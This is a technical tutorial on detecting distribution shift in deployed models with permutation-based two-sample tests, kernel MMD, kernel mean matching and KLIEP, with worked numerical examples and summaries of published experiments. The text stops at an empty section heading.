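# Detecting distribution shift with density-ratio estimators (KLIEP, uLSIF, RuLSIF) and with kernel MMD two-sample tests

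## What a two-sample test decides

A two-sample test takes two sets of data and decides whether both come from the same probability distribution. Statisticians have long had such tests for simple cases; the t-test, which compares two averages, is the best known. Since 2006, machine learning researchers have built two families of tests for more complicated data, such as images or patient records. One compares the samples using a kernel, a measure of similarity, and its main member is the test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The other estimates the ratio between the two densities. Both can detect distribution shift, a difference between the data developers checked a model on and the data it receives later.

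Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it detected, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. Suppose a hospital then uses the model mainly on patients from the group at 0.50. The performance figure from the original validation no longer holds, but each photograph still resembles some photograph in the original data, so checking for unusual individual images finds nothing. Only the mix of patients has changed, and detecting that requires comparing whole sets of images.

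Measuring accuracy again would show whether it has dropped, but this requires the correct answers, or labels, which may be unavailable even though inputs arrive all the time. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, give the example of a model that identifies skin lesions. If the diagnoses were available, nobody would need its predictions. In online retail, feedback that could serve as a label, such as returned orders or moderators' approvals, arrives slowly or never, according to Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*.

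Q is the distribution of the reference data and P is the distribution of the new data. The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that P and Q are the same. A test can declare a difference when there is none, which is a false positive or type I error, or miss a difference that exists, which is a type II error. The test's power is the probability of detecting a real difference, or one minus the probability of a type II error. The significance level is a cap on the probability of a false positive, which the user fixes beforehand, usually at 5%.

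In the formal set-up of *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2026), the cap on the false-alarm rate must hold for every pair of identical distributions. Power has no such general guarantee because it depends on how P and Q differ and on how much data there is. So a test that raises no alarm has not shown that P equals Q, since the samples may have been too small to detect a difference.

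A two-sample test can also detect a shift that has no effect on a model's outputs. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. All outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A permutation test on the representations still correctly detected all six alterations, because the distributions did differ.

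### Which shifts the inputs can reveal

Let x be an input and y its correct output. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between x and y does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Under label shift, the proportions of the outputs change but the distribution of inputs for each output does not. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example. Under concept shift, the relation between x and y changes, for instance because a new medical guideline redefines who counts as ill. Dolin and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the distribution of inputs stays the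 same, while Cobb and Van Looveren use it more broadly. Here, "pure" concept shift means the strict case.

A test on inputs alone can detect covariate shift, which is a change in the distribution of inputs. It can usually detect label shift too, because a change in the distribution of labels also changes the distribution of inputs in most cases. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If the share of flu patients rises from 5% to 20%, the share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 24%, and a test can detect that increase without using any diagnoses.

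A two-sample test on the inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of the inputs does not. The null hypothesis is then true, so a valid test at the 5% level raises an alarm at most 5% of the time, however wrong the model has become. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) supports this with simulations in which every label-free indicator changed by exactly zero under pure concept shift. Cobb and Van Looveren reasonably reply that pure concept shift is a strong assumption, and that without a particular reason to make it, looking for change in the inputs is sensible. Fraud is one case where there is such a reason. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions while they change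 the underlying fraud.

A test on pairs of inputs and outputs can detect concept shift. Pullu and colleagues ran such a test at their company, the retailer Trendyol, but the production table had no column of real outcomes, so they had to construct an artificial one.

### The permutation test

Two samples from the same distribution usually differ somewhat, so a test needs a threshold to separate chance differences from real ones. The permutation test finds one by shuffling the data between the two samples.

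Suppose three reference images have brightness 1, 2 and 4 on some scale, and three new images have brightness 3, 5 and 6. The first step is to choose a statistic, a number that grows as the samples move apart. This example uses the gap between the two averages, which is 14/3 − 7/3, or 2.33. The next step is to pool the six values, ignore which sample each came from, and compute the gap for each of the 20 ways to split them into three "new" and three "reference" values. Each row of the table covers two splits, because either group can be labeled "new".

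| One group | Other group | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 3.00 |
| **3, 5, 6** | **1, 2, 4** | **2.33 (the real split)** |
| 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 1.67 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.00 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 1, 4, 5 | 0.33 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 5 | 0.33 |

Four of the 20 splits, including the real one, have a gap of at least 2.33, so the p-value is 4/20 = 0.20. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the significance level, so it does not reject at the 5% level. With three points in each sample, the test has no power at this level, because the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four points in each sample, there are 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

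With larger samples a full list becomes impossible; 200 points against 200 allow about 10¹¹⁹ splits. The remedy is to draw a limited number of random shuffles and compute

p-value = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Badea and colleagues compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones and shuffled the reference and new labels 999 times, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/1000.

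The added 1 counts the real, unshuffled data. Without it, 19 shuffles would give a p-value of zero whenever the real statistic exceeded them all, which happens by chance one time in 20. A user who wanted at most 1% false positives would then get 5%. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) warn of this inflation in *Exact testing with random permutations*. They also prove that random shuffles give a valid test when the real data is counted, whereas earlier literature tended to treat them as an approximation to the full list.

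If P and Q are the same, the labels "new" and "reference" carry no information, and every way of assigning them to the pooled points is equally likely. The real assignment and each shuffle are then random draws from the same set of assignments. With 999 shuffles there are 1,000 statistics, and the real one is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. A p-value of 0.05 or less requires it to rank in the top 50, which has a probability of at most 50/1000, since ties can only lower it.

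This argument holds for any sample size, any distributions and any choice of statistic. The proof in *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) even covers a statistic that takes the same value for every labelling. Its p-value is always 1, so the test never gives a false positive, but it also never detects a difference.

### When the guarantee fails

The permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis every reordering of the pooled data is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but much real data does not. For example, cells from the same well and repeated measurements of one specimen are not independent replicates (*Beyond χ²*, 2026). If each sample contains ten photographs from each of 20 patients, shuffling single photographs spreads every patient across both groups. The shuffled samples are then more alike than two real groups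 of patients would be, so the test rejects too often. Shuffling whole patients, with each patient's photographs kept together, corrects this.

Time of day causes a related problem. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a classifier of animal photographs whose reference data cover day and night. Every batch from a single night differs from that reference, so the test raises an alarm each time. Strictly speaking the alarm is correct, but the operator already knew that the photographs were taken at night.

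The shuffles also have to be drawn uniformly from all possible relabellings. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which put equal numbers from each original sample in each new group, but Hemerik and Goeman explain that this invalidates the proof and leads to too many false positives.

Tuning can inflate a test's false positive rate in a less obvious way. Suppose an analyst tries eight settings, keeps the one that best separates the real samples, and then shuffles with that setting fixed. The setting was chosen to favour the real samples but not the shuffled ones, so the comparison is biased. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measures this effect in a related problem, permutation tests of predictive models. Choosing among four candidates outside the shuffles gave a false positive rate of 0.100, and choosing among eight gave 0.240. Repeating the choice inside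 every shuffle lowered the rates to 0.033 and 0.040.

One remedy is to repeat the tuning in every shuffle, which takes more computing time. The other is to tune on a separate part of the data and test on the rest, which leaves fewer points for the test and so reduces its power. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) gives the same two remedies for a kernel selected from the data. A choice that ignores the labels needs neither remedy, because it is the same in every shuffle. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) accordingly allows settings that depend only on the pooled, unlabelled sample.

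The same rule applies to preprocessing. Standardising each sample separately is a further danger, because subtracting each sample's own average removes any difference in averages before the test begins.

### Kernels, density ratios and a running example

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two data points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. With σ = 1, two identical points score 1, two points at distance 1 score 0.61, and two points at distance 3 score 0.01. MMD uses these scores to compare, roughly, the similarity of points within each sample with the similarity of points between the two samples.

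The density ratio is r(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p and q are the densities of P and Q. Where r(x) = 2, points are twice as common in the new data as in the reference data. If the distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so an estimate far from 1 is evidence of a shift.

One example can carry both ideas. Let the reference distribution Q be N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the new distribution P be N(0.5,1), the same bell curve moved half a unit to the right. Dividing the two densities cancels the constants and leaves

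r(x) = exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(0.5x − 0.125).

The ratio is 1 at x = 0.25, halfway between the two means. It is about 4 at x = 3 and about 0.2 at x = −3. It grows without limit to the right, where there is hardly any data to estimate it from. Only about one reference point in 740 lies beyond 3.

Half a unit is a modest shift, and tests on small samples will often miss it. The classical z-test, which compares the two sample averages and takes the standard deviation as known, detects it at the 5% level with probability 0.35 when each sample has 20 points, 0.71 with 50 points and 0.94 with 100. That test suits this example unusually well. If P instead kept the mean 0 and doubled its standard deviation, a permutation test on the averages, with samples of equal size, would raise an alarm about 5% of the time however large the samples, about as often as if nothing had changed. A test based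 on a kernel or a density ratio could detect the change.

Both versions of the permutation test on averages are equally valid, but one is much more useful than the other. The same can be true of statistics based on density ratios or MMD. If the data are exchangeable and the tuning doesn't invalidate the test, the permutation test controls the false positive rate at the same level for all of them. This guarantee covers a single test, so a monitor that runs one every day needs further control of false positives. Any advantage one method has in detecting shift must therefore be in its power, meaning which changes it detects and how many points it needs to detect them.

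## The kernel mean test, 2006 to 2012

A test on plain averages misses the doubled standard deviation. Comparing the averages of the squares would detect it, but an analyst rarely knows beforehand which function of the data will reveal a shift. In *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (2006), Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proposed a statistic that searches a whole class of functions at once. Their 2012 paper, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, added tighter thresholds, a faster variant and more experiments.

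For a class F of functions, the maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value, over all f in F, of (average of f under P − average of f under Q).

F must be large enough that MMD is zero only when P = Q, and small enough that the MMD computed from samples converges to its true value as the samples grow. The set of all continuous functions with values between −1 and 1 meets the first requirement but not the second. In the permutation example, where the new brightness values are 3, 5 and 6 and the reference values are 1, 2 and 4, some function in this set equals 1 at every new value and −1 at every reference value, so its two sample means differ by 2. The gap would also be 2 for almost any other pair of samples, including two from the same distribution.

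Gretton and colleagues build F from a kernel. Fixing one argument of the Gaussian kernel at a point x gives a function k(x, ·), a smooth bump centred on x. Sums of such bumps, with positive or negative weights, form a large family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function in it has a norm, which is larger for functions that are tall or change steeply. F consists of the functions with norm at most 1. Without this cap the largest gap would be infinite, because multiplying f by ten multiplies the gap by ten.

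### Mean embeddings and the witness function

The mean embedding of P is the average of the bumps centred on points from P, that is, the function μ_P(t) = average of k(x, t) for x drawn from P. It is useful because of a property of these spaces: the average of any f under P equals the inner product of f with μ_P. The gap between the two averages of f is therefore the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. For an f of norm 1, this is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and the largest value is the length of that difference. So

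MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖,

and the search over functions has a closed-form answer. Kernel mean matching, a method for estimating density ratios, relies on the same embeddings.

The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function and is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t). In the running example, with bandwidth 1, it is zero at t = 0.25, highest near 1.7 and lowest near −1.2, which means the new data have too many points on the right and too few on the left. The density ratio here keeps growing to the right, whereas the witness function returns to zero where neither distribution has data.

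MMD is always zero when P = Q, but with some kernels it is also zero for distributions that differ. With k(x, y) = xy on the real line, MMD is the absolute difference between the two means. With k(x, y) = (xy + 1)², it depends only on the means and variances, so it is zero for two distributions that share both but differ in how heavy their tails are. A kernel is called characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings, which makes MMD zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic.

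Gretton and colleagues give a short proof that, on a closed and bounded domain, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if P and Q are the same. Functions built from the kernel can come within any distance ε of any continuous function on such a domain. If MMD is zero, all the kernel functions have equal averages under P and Q, so the two averages of any continuous function differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, these averages are equal, and two distributions that agree on the average of every continuous function are the same.

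### Estimating MMD from two samples

Multiplying out the squared length leaves only averages of kernel values:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E stands for the average. The unbiased estimator replaces each term with an average over the sample, leaving out the comparison of each point with itself.

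In the example of six brightness values, the kernel with bandwidth 1 equals 0.6065 for points at distance 1, 0.1353 at distance 2, 0.0111 at distance 3 and almost 0 at larger distances.

- The new values 3, 5 and 6 form three pairs, with an average of (0.1353 + 0.0111 + 0.6065)/3 = 0.2510.
- The reference values 1, 2 and 4 form three pairs with the same distances, so their average is also 0.2510.
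- Between the samples there are nine pairs: three at distance 1, two at distance 2, one at distance 3 and three further apart. Their average is 0.2336.

The estimate is 0.2510 + 0.2510 − 2 × 0.2336, or about 0.035. Eight of the 20 ways to split the six values give an estimate at least this large, so the permutation p-value is 0.40, compared with 0.20 for the difference in averages. For example, the split 3, 4, 5 against 1, 2, 6 now ranks above the real one. Its group averages differ by only 1, but the first group lies between the 2 and the 6 of the second, which raises the MMD estimate.

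The unbiased estimate can be negative. For the interleaved split 2, 4, 6 against 1, 3, 5, it is −0.50. A second estimator also includes each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for the Gaussian kernel. This estimator is never negative, but it is biased upwards. For the six values, it gives 0.53 instead of 0.035. When the two samples are the same size, both estimators rank the splits identically, so the permutation test gives the same p-value with either.

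### How the bandwidth governs power

In the running example the population value has a simple formula. At bandwidth 1, two points from the same distribution have an average similarity of 1/√3 = 0.577, and a point from P and a point from Q have 0.577 × exp(−0.25/6) = 0.554. So

MMD² = 2 · (1/√3) · (1 − exp(−0.25/6)) ≈ 0.047.

For a general bandwidth σ, the 1/√3 becomes σ/√(σ² + 2) and the 6 becomes 2(σ² + 2). MMD² approaches zero as σ goes to zero or infinity, because with a tiny bandwidth every point is similar only to itself, and with a huge one all points are equally similar.

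One extreme is still worse than the other, because the noise in the estimate also depends on the bandwidth. The table gives MMD² for the running example and the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate of MMD² when both samples, of 100 points each, come from Q. The last column uses a different P, with mean 0 and twice the standard deviation of Q.

| Bandwidth | MMD², shifted mean | Standard deviation when P = Q | Ratio, shifted mean | Ratio, doubled standard deviation |
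|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00086 | 0.0020 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0059 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.0077 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.00028 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.0000028 | 8.8 | 0.02 |

A test at the 5% level needs an estimate roughly two of these standard deviations above zero. At bandwidth 0.01 the estimate is too noisy to detect either shift. At bandwidth 100 the MMD² of the shifted mean is about 1,900 times smaller than at bandwidth 1, yet the shift is easier to detect, because for a very large bandwidth σ the estimate is approximately the squared difference between the sample averages divided by σ². The test then compares averages, so it works well for a shifted mean but is nearly insensitive to a change in spread. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* contains a general version of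 this result.

That 2014 paper shows that, in d dimensions, power against a shifted mean does not depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth is at least of order √d, and that smaller bandwidths typically reduce power.

The bandwidth has no such effect on false positives. In simulations of a related problem, testing whether two conditional distributions differ, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tried six bandwidths between 0.1 and 10. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% for all six, but the smallest and largest gave noticeably lower power.

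### Setting the threshold

When P = Q, the difference between the two sample embeddings is pure noise. It has components in many independent directions, each of them roughly normal in large samples, and MMD² adds up their squares. With m points in each sample, the distribution of m times the unbiased estimate approaches that of

λ₁(z₁² − 2) + λ₂(z₂² − 2) + λ₃(z₃² − 2) + …,

where the z's are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2. This is an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables, shifted to have mean zero. The weights λ depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of the data, so no single printed table of thresholds can exist, as it does for the t-test.

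The formula also explains why power grows with sample size. Under the null hypothesis the estimate shrinks towards zero like 1/m, while for any fixed difference between P and Q it settles at a positive number, so the probability of detecting that difference tends to 1. At a fixed sample size, no test can guarantee a high probability of detecting every difference. Gretton and colleagues give an example in which m² points are drawn from P, and Q is the distribution that samples uniformly from those points with replacement. More than 60% of the time, a sample of m points from Q contains no repeats, and it is then a sample from P.

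The authors offered three kinds of threshold. Large-deviation bounds hold for every distribution and every sample size. For the biased estimate of MMD (not squared), with a Gaussian kernel and the 5% level, the bound is

√(2/m) · (1 + √(2 log 20)) ≈ 4.88/√m.

With 100 points per sample, the threshold is 0.49, while the true MMD in the running example is √0.047 = 0.22. The threshold falls to the true value only at about 500 points per sample, whereas the z-test detects this shift 94% of the time with 100. A similar bound for the unbiased estimate of MMD² is 6.92/√m, which falls to the true value of 0.047 only at about 21,600 points per sample. Because both bounds must hold even for the worst possible distribution, tests based on them require much more data than necessary.

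Approximations to the null distribution are much less wasteful. The 2006 paper fitted Pearson curves, a flexible family of distributions, to the variance and skewness of the estimate. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Fast, Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Test*, later estimated the weights λ directly from the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values. They proved that the resulting threshold converges to the correct one, which is not guaranteed for the Pearson curves or a faster Gamma approximation. Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy on small samples, though. On extracts from Canadian parliamentary debates, the eigenvalue method missed far more differences in topic than the alternatives when it had fewer than 30 extracts per sample.

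The remaining option is the permutation test, which the eigenvalue paper calls the bootstrap even though the reshuffling is done without replacement. On neural recordings with 500 points per sample, 500 reshuffles took 8.1 seconds, compared with 2.9 for the eigenvalue method and 0.08 for the Gamma approximation, and all three detected every difference. Of the three, only the permutation test has a false positive guarantee that holds exactly at every sample size.

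### What the experiments found

The main experiments in the 2012 paper used pairs of real data sets known to differ: recordings from the visual cortex of macaques with and without a nerve impulse, gene activity in healthy and tumour tissue, and gene activity in two subtypes of cancer. In each repetition, both samples came from one data set, to count false positives, or one came from each, to count misses. The table gives the percentage of real differences missed at the 5% level. The Friedman–Rafsky test joins all the points in the shortest possible network and counts the links between the two samples. The Hall–Tajvidi test counts how many of each point's nearest neighbours come from the other sample.

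| Data (points per sample; dimensions) | MMD, reshuffling | MMD, large-deviation bound | t-test | Friedman–Rafsky | Hall–Tajvidi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recordings I (4,000; 63) | 0.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Neural recordings II (1,000; 100) | 3.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Healthy and tumour tissue (25; 12,600) | 1.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 35.7 |
| Cancer subtypes (25; 2,118) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

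The choice of threshold made more difference than the choice of statistic. With reshuffling, MMD rarely missed a difference, even with 25 patients and 12,600 genes, and it gave false positives in 0.9% to 5.4% of repetitions. But with the large-deviation bound, it was useless on three of the four data sets. The Friedman–Rafsky test did about as well as MMD here, so these results don't show that MMD is the best test for such data.

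A second set of experiments, on matching columns between databases, showed a clearer difference between the two tests. On census data with 386 points per sample, MMD with reshuffling missed 2.7% of the differences between columns and the Friedman–Rafsky test missed 22.5%. On protein data both missed 17.2%, but the Friedman–Rafsky test also raised false alarms 9.7% of the time. Of the tests compared, only MMD could be applied to samples of graphs, such as protein structures, because it needs only a kernel between objects.

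The evidence for MMD's power on high-dimensional data is weaker than it first looked. In one simulation with 250 points per sample, Gretton and colleagues varied the dimension up to 2,500 and found that MMD kept most of its power against a difference in means. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues report in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) that Gretton and colleagues told them the means differed in every coordinate, so each added dimension brought more evidence of a difference and made the problem easier. When Reddi and colleagues shifted the mean in only one coordinate, which keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions constant as dimension grows, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

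### Quadratic cost and a linear-time version

The estimator compares every point with every other. For 10,000 points per sample that means about 200 million kernel values, and a sample ten times larger needs a hundred times as many. The 2012 paper therefore added a linear-time estimator. It takes two new points and two reference points at a time, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

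moves on to the next four points, and averages the results. With 10,000 points per sample this takes 20,000 kernel values, and the computer need not store the data. Since the terms are independent, their average is approximately normal, so the threshold comes from an ordinary normal table and requires no reshuffling.

The linear-time test has much less power per data point than the quadratic test. In the running example at bandwidth 1, the normal approximation gives it a power of only about 0.14 with 100 points per sample, and it needs about 3,000 to match the z-test with 100. It can still be the better choice when data are plentiful and computing time is short. On three of four data sets, the linear-time test reached a given miss rate with far less computation than the quadratic test, though it used many more points. On the fourth, a set of neural recordings, the two tests needed about the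 same computation to reach a miss rate of zero. Gretton and colleagues recommend the quadratic test for small samples and the linear-time test for very large ones, possibly after trying a t-test, which takes even less computation and was enough on three of the four data sets.

### The median heuristic

All these tests need a bandwidth. From 2006 on, Gretton and colleagues set it to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, as a compromise between very small and very large bandwidths, where MMD² approaches zero. In the running example this gives about 0.98, close to the bandwidth of 1 used above. The rule doesn't depend on which sample each point came from, so the permutation test remains valid.

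The median heuristic is a rule of thumb, and it fails when the data vary on a large scale but the two distributions differ on a small one. Suppose the data form many tight clusters about ten units apart. The median distance will be ten or more, and with a bandwidth of 10, two points one unit apart have a kernel value of 0.995. A change in the shape of the clusters then barely affects any kernel value.

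In 2012, Gretton, Sriperumbudur and colleagues tested a case like this in *Optimal kernel choice for large-scale two-sample tests*. Both distributions were five-by-five grids of Gaussian clusters in the plane, with round clusters in one and stretched clusters in the other. With 10,000 points per sample, the linear-time test with the median bandwidth detected the difference only 5% of the time, which is how often a test at the 5% level rejects when the distributions are identical.

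For the linear-time test, the same authors showed that the probability of a miss depends on the kernel only through the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation. They proposed estimating this ratio on part of the data, choosing the kernel with the highest estimate, and testing on the rest. In the grid experiment, this worked better than every alternative they tried, including cross-validation and picking the kernel with the largest MMD. Their convergence proof covers weighted combinations of a fixed list of kernels. Tuning the bandwidth of a single Gaussian kernel over a continuous range was still an open problem at the end of 2012.

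## Estimating the density ratio directly: kernel mean matching and KLIEP, 2006 to 2008

MMD compares two distributions without estimating either density. Estimating the density ratio p/q in the obvious way, by dividing an estimate of p from the new data by an estimate of q from the reference data, works badly because division magnifies errors wherever the estimate of q is small.

In the running example, the densities at x = 3 are p = 0.0175 and q = 0.0044, so their ratio is 3.96. If the estimate of q is 0.002 too low, the ratio becomes 7.2, and if it is 0.004 too low, the ratio becomes 41. At x = 0, where q is 0.399, an error of 0.004 only moves the ratio from 0.88 to 0.89. Errors of this size are common at x = 3, since about 87% of samples of 100 reference points contain none beyond 3. In many dimensions, almost every region has as few points as this tail, and the number of points needed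 for a density estimate of a given quality grows exponentially with the dimension.

Estimating the densities is also a harder problem than necessary, because two densities determine their ratio but can't be recovered from it. For example, if P and Q are the same distribution with twenty peaks, the ratio is 1 everywhere, but estimating each density separately means finding all twenty peaks twice. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, connect this argument with the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle of avoiding density estimation when it is harder than the task at hand.

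### Reweighting training data

The researchers who first estimated the ratio directly wanted to correct for a shift, not to detect one. They assumed covariate shift. A model trained on reference data has a low average loss under Q, but its users care about its loss under P. Since p(x) = r(x)q(x),

average loss under P = average under Q of r(x) × loss.

So a developer can train on the old labelled data as if it were new, without labelling any new data, by multiplying each point's loss by the density ratio at that point. In the running example, a reference point at 1.5 gets weight 1.87 and a point at −1.5 gets weight 0.42.

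If the model is flexible enough to represent the true relation between input and output, ordinary training finds that relation without weights, given enough data. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, agree but note that very flexible models are too noisy on small samples. In practice, developers choose models of moderate complexity, for which the weights matter.

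### Kernel mean matching

Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, found the weights with the mean embeddings from the MMD test. Give each reference point yᵢ a weight βᵢ, and choose the weights that bring the weighted embedding of the reference data as close as possible to the embedding of the new data xⱼ:

minimise ‖ average of βᵢ k(yᵢ, ·) − average of k(xⱼ, ·) ‖².

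With every weight equal to 1, this objective is the biased estimate of MMD². If both distributions were known exactly and the kernel were Gaussian, the minimum would be zero, and the weights that reach it would be the density ratio. On samples, Huang and colleagues keep each weight between 0 and a cap B, and keep the average weight close to 1, within a set tolerance. Minimizing the objective under these constraints is a convex quadratic program, a standard kind of problem in which every local minimum is also a global one.

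In the earlier brightness example, the reference values are 1, 2 and 4, the new values are 3, 5 and 6, and the bandwidth is 1. If the weights must average exactly 1, the solution is 0.24, 0.87 and 1.88, so the brightest reference image counts almost eight times as much as the darkest. The biased estimate of MMD² falls from 0.53 to 0.37. It can't reach zero because no reference value lies near 5 or 6, and reweighting can't add one.

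Huang and colleagues also bounded the gap between the two embeddings when the weights equal the true density ratio. The bound is proportional to √(B²/m + 1/n), for m reference points, n new points and a ratio that never exceeds B. If the ratio reaches 10, then 10,000 reference points give the same guarantee as 100 would if it never exceeded 1. In the running example the ratio has no upper limit, so the bound gives no guarantee.

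In 23 experiments with biased training samples drawn from standard data sets, kernel mean matching always gave a lower error than no weighting and was the most accurate method in 13. It was sometimes more accurate than weights computed from the true sampling probabilities. On the abalone data, the error was 0.6 with kernel mean matching, 1.1 with the true weights and 1.0 with none. One plausible reason is that correct weights can be very large, so a few points determine the model.

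Kernel mean matching has no good way to choose its bandwidth. Huang and colleagues reused the bandwidth of the classifier they were training. Cross-validation, which fits on part of the data and scores the fit on the rest, can't be used because the method gives weights only at the reference points it was fitted to. Scoring the final classifier instead is circular, since under covariate shift a fair score needs the weights. Extending the weights to new points and scoring the match between embeddings doesn't work either. MMD goes to zero as the bandwidth grows, whatever the weights, so the score would favour bandwidths too large to be useful. The usual fallback is the median heuristic, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori wrote in *Density Ratio Estimation* that they saw no strong justification for it.

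### How KLIEP fits the ratio

The Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) was designed to have a natural criterion for choosing the bandwidth. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, model the ratio as a function that can be evaluated anywhere, a sum of Gaussian bumps:

r̂(x) = θ₁k(x, c₁) + θ₂k(x, c₂) + … , with every θ at least 0.

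The centres c are at most 100 points chosen at random from the new data. The ratio is large where new data are dense and reference data are sparse, so the model needs most of its kernels there.

An estimate of the ratio is also an estimate of the new density, namely p̂(x) = r̂(x)q(x). KLIEP makes p̂ as close as possible to p in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under P of log(p/p̂). Substituting for p̂ gives

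KL(p ‖ p̂) = (average of log r under P) − (average of log r̂ under P).

The first term doesn't depend on θ, so the best θ is the one that makes the second average largest. That average needs only the new data, and q has dropped out. It returns through a constraint. Since p̂ is a density, r̂ must average 1 under Q. Without this constraint, multiplying r̂ by ten would raise every logarithm by 2.3, and there would be no maximum. The problem is therefore to

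maximise the average of log r̂(xⱼ) over the new data, subject to r̂(yᵢ) averaging 1 over the reference data.

The objective is concave, so simple hill-climbing reaches the global maximum:

1. Compute the matrix A of kernel values between new points and centres, and the vector b, whose entries are the average kernel values between the reference points and each centre. Start from any positive θ.
2. Take a small step along the gradient. Each coefficient rises in proportion to the sum, over new points, of the kernel value divided by the current r̂ at that point, so new points with a low estimated ratio have the most influence.
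3. Add the multiple of b that brings the reference average b·θ back to 1.
4. Set negative coefficients to zero, and divide θ by b·θ so that the average is 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until θ stops changing.

For the six brightness values with bandwidth 1 and centres at 3, 5 and 6, the solution is θ = (0.57, 0, 16.5). The middle coefficient is exactly zero, which often happens with KLIEP because it doesn't allow negative coefficients. The estimated ratios at the reference values 1, 2 and 4 are 0.08, 0.35 and 2.57, which average 1. They rank the images in the same order as the weights from kernel mean matching but are more extreme. At the new values 3, 5 and 6, the estimates are 0.75, 10.1 and 16.5.

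### Choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation

The KLIEP objective is a log-likelihood, so it can score a fit on held-out data. Cross-validation splits the new data into five parts, fits KLIEP on four, and computes the average log ratio on the fifth. This is repeated for each part, and the bandwidth with the highest average is chosen. (The text of the paper has "minimizes" at this step, but the pseudo-code correctly takes the maximum.) The scores are comparable because the average log ratio estimates the same quantity for every bandwidth, whereas the quantity MMD measures changes with the bandwidth.

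KLIEP's cross-validation splits only the new data. The KLIEP paper presents this as an advantage because its setting has few labelled training points and many unlabelled new points. Monitoring a deployed model usually involves a large reference set and a small batch of new data, so cross-validation divides the smaller sample.

### What the experiments showed

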